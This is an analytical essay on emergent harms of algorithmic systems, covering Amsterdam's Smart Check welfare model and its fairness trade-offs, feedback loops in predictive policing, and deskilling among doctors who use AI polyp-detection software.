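The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

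Whether a model is "more likely to wrongly select" one group can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects which group appears worse off. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
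| False positive rate | Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the flagged people who had nothing to investigate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the last because flags on them were more often mistakes. The table implies that about 47% of applications from Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, compared with 60% of those from non-Dutch applicants.

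An invented example shows why such a difference makes the measures conflict. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 100 applications worth investigating in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, a model catches half of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In group A it makes 50 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 64% of the flags are wrong. In group B it makes 100 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 44% are wrong.

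If a share *p* of a group warrants investigation, and the model flags a share *t* of those people and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the false discovery rate is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *p*, their false discovery rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags. The developer could equalise the rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then *t* or *f* would no longer match.

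As Amsterdam closed the gap in wrong flags, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This isn't true in every case, because a model that makes fewer mistakes overall can narrow several gaps at once.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This was sensible, because that burden is the system's main harm. It was also a political choice about who should bear the mistakes, and elected councillors had little part in it. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

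### How reweighting works

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. The table shows the simplest form of this method, using invented numbers for 1,000 training cases.

| Training cases | Number | Weight of each case | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
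| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

1. Count the cases in each group. Here 40% of the Western cases are investigation-worthy, compared with 65% of the non-Western ones.
2. Choose weights that make the two shares equal. The investigation-worthy cases now make up half of the weighted total in both groups.
3. Train the model again with these weights, so that a mistake on a case with weight 1.43 costs it almost twice as much as a mistake on a case with weight 0.77.

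The model isn't given applicants' nationality, but some of its features may be more common among non-Western applicants. In the original data, such a feature would be correlated with the label "investigation-worthy" partly because the applicants who had it were more often non-Western, and the model would add points for it. The weights weaken that correlation.

If past caseworkers were too hard on non-Western applicants, the weights correct for that bias. But if those applications did contain more errors, perhaps because the forms are harder for newcomers, the weights make the model less accurate. Nobody can tell which is true from the training data alone, because the same caseworkers labeled it.

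The repair worked by the city's chosen measure. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the wrong flags were now spread almost evenly between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Even before the reweighting, parents who cared for children full-time had been more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened afterward. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. It could have found the problem before the pilot, since the journalists later found it in data the city already held.

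Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials about this kind of side effect. He wrote that a model might be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. Officials had set the start for March 2023, according to the Pulitzer Center, while Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. The Algorithm Register gives April to July. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) and openresearch.amsterdam both give April to August. Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, draws on the city's final evaluation and reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Applicants could opt out, but none did. This time, a flagged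 applicant could face a real investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and hardly improved the chance that an investigation was warranted. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged.

The city judged the model's effectiveness more favourably, and Çapkurt reports that its final evaluation found the model better than the manual process at selecting applications worth investigating. The model's effectiveness may be hard to judge partly because there was little to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. Unless caseworkers screened those applications without seeing the scores,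 any comparison has to rely on how caseworkers performed in other months, with other applicants.

### From half the cases to one in fourteen

Investigations rose because the model had learned from files in which more than half the cases merited investigation, and the city then used it on ordinary applications, where such cases are much rarer. The share of cases that are truly positive is called the base rate, and a change in it can make a model's predictions unreliable even if the model still tells cases apart as well as before.

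The table applies a hypothetical model to 1,000 applications at two base rates. The model flags 70% of the applications that warrant investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the others. These percentages are not Smart Check's real figures.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy applications | 500 | 70 |
| Other applications | 500 | 930 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 49 |
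| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 70% | about 15% |

Precision collapses because there are now so many more innocent applications to make mistakes on. The model would also flag 328 people out of 1,000, when the caseworkers flagged about 70. (The 7% is itself only the share that caseworkers flagged. The true share of investigation-worthy applications could be higher or lower.)

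A higher threshold would raise precision. If the model wrongly flagged only 3% of the other applications and still caught 40% of the 70 worth investigating, it would make 28 correct flags and about 28 wrong ones. That is a precision of 50%, but the model would miss 42 applications worth investigating.

Smart Check flagged about 26% of the applications in the pilot, which fits this explanation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. An assessor could have predicted the problem with simple arithmetic, since the city had both percentages on file before the pilot. The city had also run its first model on eleven months of real applications, which gave it a good opportunity to reset the threshold.

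The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't claim to know the cause. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the older files. Chance is also a serious possibility. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model wrongly flagged men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in six.

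The pilot was big enough to raise a suspicion of bias but probably too small to confirm it, let alone to check for bias against migrant women or single parents separately. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. More data might have settled the matter, but collecting it would have exposed more applicants to a model the team already distrusted.

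### Did the assessment fail?

In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. In April 2024 the council agreed to abandon Smart Check for good. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

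Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Its tests supported this, and the experts it consulted had approved. But the city could have measured two of the failures, the excess of flags and the bias against parents, with data it already had, so these were gaps in this particular assessment. Only the reversed bias looks like a harm that a competent assessor could not have found before the pilot, and it may not have been a stable property of the model.

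A kinder reading is that the pilot was itself part of the assessment, and that it succeeded. The city learned within months, from fewer than 1,600 applications, that it could not vouch for the model. It could also stop with little disruption, because it still had the staff and procedures to go back to. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that finding a solution takes trial and error, and "You have to pay that cost." That trial and error included needless investigations of some applicants during the pilot.

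The decision to stop was more satisfactory than the reason for it. Groot Wassink had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can do this, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce it. A pilot held to that standard will fail however good the model is. The city would have learned more if it had decided beforehand how large a gap between groups it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to detect a gap of that size.

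The Participation Council and de Zwart could reply that the city should have stopped the project before the pilot. They had argued, in part, that the model would discriminate, and the pilot gave that prediction some support. But the Council had objected specifically to age, which the team removed, and de Zwart's example was migrant women. Nobody seems to have warned that Dutch applicants would fare worse. De Zwart did predict more generally that fixing the model for one group would not protect others, and the results for parents support him.

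Their other objections were about legitimacy. They questioned whether it was right to subject every applicant to automated profiling when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next. These objections would have been just as strong if the pilot had succeeded, so its failure doesn't prove them right, and no bias test could have answered them. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said of such political and ethical questions, "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox". The people the city planned to screen had objected a year before the pilot, and the city treated their objection as feedback on the design.

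### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, it went back to a screening process that its own analysis had found to be biased. While testing the first model, the team had checked how often caseworkers wrongly flagged each group. Caseworkers were more likely to make this mistake with women and with Dutch nationals, the same groups that later did worse in the pilot. Few organisations compare a model's errors with those of the existing process before they deploy it, and without this comparison the city could not have known whether Smart Check was better or worse than what it replaced.

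Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found the outcome hard to accept because the city had held the model to a standard that its caseworkers did not meet, and then left the caseworkers in place. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was less surprised, since the Council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot prevent bias altogether, because everyone has some. He announced another pilot, in which enforcement staff would add random checks to the ones they make on suspicion, to find out whether bias affects whom they pick. Random checks would also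 measure how often errors occur among people nobody suspected, a figure Smart Check's developers never had.

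## Predictive policing and the data it creates

Amsterdam's model learned from old files that caseworkers had selected. Police forecasting software, by contrast, can learn every day from records its own forecasts helped produce. A small bias in those records can therefore grow after launch, even if the software works as intended.

Place-based predictive policing divides a city into small squares and forecasts which will have the most crime, so that police know where to patrol. The best-known product is PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used. Its algorithm comes from earthquake research. Each square has a base rate of crime, every recorded crime raises the square's forecast, and the increase then fades, much like the risk of aftershocks. PredPol's founders called it race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

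Residents report some crimes to the police, such as burglaries. Officers discover others, such as drug possession, but only in the places they go. If the forecast sends more patrols to a district, police record more of its offences, and the next forecast is higher even if people there commit no more crime than before.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measures drug use without relying on police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density. Drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely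 non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have targeted each square. Black residents would have been targeted at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. The algorithm was only reproducing a bias already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop.

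Another simulation of the same year tested the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed in every square the algorithm targeted. The algorithm used these extra crimes in its forecasts for the following days, and the gap between targeted and untargeted squares widened. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect in Oakland but not its real size.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which mostly happens indoors, and that the feedback loop would appear even if the map of drug use were wrong. The second reply is convincing about the mechanism, but the study never observed a police department using the software. The Markup (2021),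 a news outlet that investigates technology, points this out and explains that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model is an urn in which each ball stands for a recorded incident and its colour for the district. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to that district. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

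If two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives in the urn model settles at a random value rather than an even split. The odds of each value depend only on the records at the start, so a district that begins with 60 of 100 records will on average keep 60% of the patrols in the long run. If the rates differ at all, every patrol eventually goes to the district with more crime, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%.

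Suppose that two districts, North and South, have 50 records each, and the department allocates 100 patrol visits a day in proportion to those records. A visit turns up an incident 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South, so allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give South 52.4% of them. On the first day, 50 visits to each district add an average of 5 records in North and 5.5 in South, which gives South 50.2% of the next day's patrols. If South has a share *s* of the records, its expected share of the new ones is 0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)). This is larger than *s* as long as both districts have records, so South's share of patrols tends to keep rising even after it passes 52.4%.

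| Time since launch | South's share of patrols if the software keeps all records | South's share if 1% of records expire each day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 month | 53% | 54% |
| 1 year | 59% | 64% |
| 10 years | 64% | 97% |
| 100 years | 69% | nearly 100% |

These are average paths, and chance alone could easily move South's share by five points in either direction. When the software keeps every record, each new one is a tiny part of a growing total, so the drift becomes very slow. Software that discards old records drifts much faster. PredPol is closer to this second kind because it gives recent crimes more weight. In either case, South would get 53% or 54% of patrols in a one-month pilot, which looks like a good match to the crime rates.

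Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The model started with 609 past records for the first area and 379 for the second, and a small share of the records expired each day. It eventually sent all patrols to the first area.

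Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district without patrols. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and South 53.6% instead of 52.4%. Errors that small would hardly matter, but reporting varies between districts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate.

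### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the forecasting software alone and filters the data going into it. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the department should throw away 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other district. Suppose South has drifted to 60% of the patrols. Its 60 visits produce 6.6 discoveries, of which the department keeps 40%, or 2.64. North's 40 visits produce 4 discoveries, of which it keeps 60%, or 2.4. The ratio of 2.64 to 2.4 is 11 to 10, the true ratio of the crime rates. (Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.)

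In the urn simulations, the correction brought the patrols to approximately the right shares. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's own algorithm, the forecasts, which had fluctuated wildly from run to run, stayed near the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

The department needs to know where its patrols went and whether a resident or an officer recorded each incident first, because incidents that residents report shouldn't go through the same filter as those that officers discover. It must also keep some patrols in every district, since a filter can't recover records from a place nobody visited. The harder requirement is that discoveries per visit track the true crime rate. If officers search people more aggressively in South, the corrected data will still overstate South's crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported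 incidents don't follow real crime, and that considerable evidence shows reporting is skewed.

### Risk on the data a model brings about

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A video platform that expects a viewer to like a clip shows it prominently, so the viewer is more likely to watch it.

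In ordinary machine learning, a model's risk is its average error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* is drawn from D(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss (a penalty for errors) and *Z* for a case, such as a square on the map and the crime recorded there. D(*θ*) is the distribution of cases that results from using the model. *θ* appears twice in the formula because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data used to evaluate them.

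A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about, so retraining it on that data gives the same model. In the urn, "all crime is in South" is stable because every patrol goes to South, every discovered incident comes from there, and the records match the model perfectly. "All crime is in North" would be just as stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we already believe.

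Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and has a clear minimum, and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Each round of retraining then changes the model less than the round before. The response is weak enough if the sensitivity *ε*, the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters, is less than *γ*/*β*. Here *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss.

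Police patrols can easily violate these conditions. Suppose a department patrols a street whenever the forecast risk of burglary is at least 50%, and a patrol always prevents a burglary that would otherwise happen. After a burglary, the retrained model forecasts another, and the patrol prevents it. The model then forecasts no burglary, the patrol stays away, and the burglar returns. The forecasts alternate forever, and every one is wrong. This happens because a tiny change in the forecast at the threshold switches the patrol on or off. Sending patrols only to the squares with the highest forecasts creates the same abrupt switch.

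A test on past data cannot estimate performative risk by itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of a new model *θ* into two parts, where *φ* is the model or practice that produced the existing data:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*))]

The first term is the error on existing data, which a standard accuracy test measures. The bracketed term is how much the error rises or falls because the data change. Before launch there are no data from D(*θ*), and a larger sample of old records doesn't help estimate this term.

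An assessor can still estimate the missing term with enough knowledge of how people will respond. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) shows that old data are enough for some simple kinds of response if the learner knows, at least approximately, the kind and strength of the effect. It also proves that learning is impossible if the response can be arbitrary. Before deployment, an assessor of predictive policing would therefore need a measurement of how many more incidents officers record, and how many they deter, for each additional patrol.

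More recently, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for finding stable models that works even when decisions use thresholds. The method switches at random between several models and needs far fewer deployments than earlier methods. But the learner must still deploy models and observe what happens, and the paper proves that in the worst case the number of deployments cannot fall much further.

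Stability, meaning that a model's predictions match the outcomes it causes, is also a weak goal. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a case in which a stable model has the highest performative risk of all the available models. A police department that monitored only whether crime turned up where the software predicted could report success even if the predictions had helped produce the match.

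### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence against the fear that predictive policing is biased comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had spare time on duty. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

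Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of days. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). On algorithm days, total arrests did not rise across the divisions but roughly doubled inside the boxes.

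| Division | Arrests in the analyst's boxes (Black / Latino / white) | Arrests in the algorithm's boxes (Black / Latino / white) |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 2 / 23 / 8 | 9 / 37 / 15 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 9 / 19 / 6 | 15 / 31 / 11 |
| Southwest | 71 / 25 / 6 | 158 / 44 / 6 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill. This explanation is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that officers arrested people more readily just because a computer had marked the spot.

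The trial could have detected a large, immediate change in who was arrested, but there were too few arrests inside the boxes to rule out a moderate one. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points lower to 17 points higher on algorithm days. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who also had access to police data. If both sent patrols to the same over-policed streets, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say that they couldn't tell from their analysis whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest.

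The design was even less suited to finding a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so an incident officers recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps for both. Any slow drift would have affected both sides of the comparison and largely cancelled out. Researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for years and follow where patrols went to detect the drift. Semsar and colleagues also note that the analysis did not examine how patrols concentrate over long-term use.

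The trial and the Oakland simulation conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of crime data. The algorithm in Los Angeles learned from property crimes that victims mostly report themselves, for which the urn model predicts a weak loop. Lum and Isaac used drug crime, which police mostly discover. Brantingham and colleagues accept this distinction and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if the data shift towards arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over. The published version discloses that Brantingham and Mohler, two of its three authors, co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company. Their ties to the company don't affect the arithmetic, but they are a reason to want a replication.

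### The loop in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues tested how far the Oakland result generalises by using real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of traditional hotspot policing, which maps where recorded crime has been densest. They ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

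The loop appeared again under PredPol, with patrols becoming more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The same happened under the traditional method in six settings when it used one month of records, and in three when it used a year's. But over the 300 days PredPol was on average fairer and more accurate than the traditional methods, even though its bias usually grew faster. The systems could therefore rank differently after one month than after three years.

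The direction of the racial bias was harder to predict. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol was trained on records of aggravated assault, but in most settings they drifted towards white neighbourhoods when it was trained on all recorded crime. An assessor who had read only the Oakland study would have expected the first result but probably not the second.

The Baltimore simulation assumes that police records include every crime, that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and that patrols don't deter anyone. The last assumption matters a great deal because a patrol that prevents crime lowers the next forecast, which works against the feedback loop in the urn model. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response (2026)* models police who suppress burglary but respond to out-of-date figures. They suppress one hotspot but arrive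 too late to stop another forming elsewhere. Depending on which effect is stronger, patrols could become stuck in one district or follow crime around the city.

### Predictable in kind, uncertain in size

The kind of harm was foreseeable. Lum and Isaac point out that criminologists have known since at least the nineteenth century that police records are neither a complete count of crime nor a representative sample. Someone who knew this, and knew that the software would direct patrols and then be trained on the results, could have predicted the feedback loop without mathematics. Lum and Isaac also identified the likely victims, residents of low-income and non-white areas that police already patrolled heavily. Their paper came five years after the Los Angeles trial began, but about two years before Baltimore started using predictive policing. According to Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore's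 police did not first evaluate the tools' long-term tendencies. The risk is now familiar. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation (2026)*, a British study, lists feedback loops among the drawbacks of hotspot mapping, and the EU AI Act has a rule on them.

The size of the effect was only partly foreseeable. Before launch, a department can count how many of its records come from officers' discoveries, which is enough to distinguish a case like Oakland's drug arrests from one like Los Angeles's burglaries. It can also simulate several years of retraining on its own data, as Semsar and colleagues recommend. But the result will depend on how hard officers look for crime in the squares they are sent to and how much their presence deters it, and the department can't estimate either from old records. A forecast for a particular city would therefore have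 to be a wide range, and in Baltimore it might not even have identified which neighbourhoods would get too many patrols.

A department could narrow the range after launch by sending a small share of patrols to squares chosen at random. The crimes these patrols found would give the department a sample that the forecasts had not selected. Amsterdam later planned similar random checks for its welfare office. The department would have to continue the random patrols for as long as it used the software, because the drift in the urn example was barely visible after a month.

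## Colonoscopy assistance and doctors' unaided skill

Doctors who come to rely on software that helps them find growths in the bowel may find fewer on their own than they did before they had it. This loss of skill is an emergent harm because it develops only through repeated use.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over the years, so the doctor removes them. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

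Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software mostly helps doctors detect tiny adenomas that were already in view, so it might raise the rate without preventing as many cancers as more careful inspection would.

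### A green box on the screen

GI Genius was the first software of this type to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in April 2021. It sits between the camera and the screen. A neural network examines the video and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do. Innolitics' *GI Genius*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, reports that the box appeared on average 1.27 seconds before experts watching the same video noticed the polyp. The FDA required the software to be faster than doctors because a box that appears after the doctor has spotted the polyp is useless. But a doctor who works with the software gets less practice at spotting polyps first.

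In the 263-patient trial behind the approval, doctors found adenomas in 55.1% of patients with the software and 42.0% without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 such trials that found rates of 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Some newer trials found a smaller benefit, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial with highly experienced doctors, found none. All of these trials compared examinations with and without the software over the same period, and were not designed to measure whether the doctors' unaided skill had changed since they started using it.

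### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics in a trial that switched the software on automatically on some days and off on others. This allowed the researchers to look for a change in doctors' unaided skill. They collected records of diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before and three months after the clinics introduced the software in late 2021. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

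| Period | Software | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four clinics.

Researchers who arrived after the introduction and compared the two kinds of days would have reported that the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. That is correct for those months, but 25.3% is still lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without any software. If *U*₀ is the unaided rate before the introduction, *U*₁ the unaided rate afterwards and *A* the rate with the software on, then:

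*A* − *U*₁ = (*A* − *U*₀) + (*U*₀ − *U*₁)

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

A trial measures the left-hand side of the equation. A clinic deciding whether to buy the software needs to know *A* − *U*₀, the change from its current practice. The remaining term is the skill loss, which is included in the trial's result as a benefit of the software. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, because random assignment makes the two groups of patients comparable, but the same doctors examine both groups.

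Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the benefit in many earlier trials. Zhou replies that it depends on whether the doctors in each comparison group had already used the software, which nobody has checked trial by trial. The Polish figures are too imprecise to show that the software made the clinics worse overall, since both the 2.9-point gain and the 3.1-point loss could be due to chance.

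### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The clinics did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of these examinations.

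But this answer strengthens another objection, because patients from a waiting list may differ from those the clinics saw before. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, because they did not know it for 37% of the patients.

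The detection rate with the software on doesn't show why the unaided rate fell. We would expect a lower unaided rate and a partial recovery with the software if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors had become less attentive and the software made up for some of it.

The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That is a weaker explanation for the fall at all four clinics. Zhou points out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

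Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits changed instead. This seems more likely to me than a loss of ability, and it fits an eye-tracking experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but that doesn't help a patient who is examined without the software.

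It is not clear that any patient was harmed. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). In their reply to published letters, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who no longer need to scan every frame may spend the effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, and that the change becomes unsafe only if clinics don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails.

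### What later studies found

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%. But three doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. The difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

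By a rough calculation, the change among experienced doctors was between a 5-point fall and a 3-point rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

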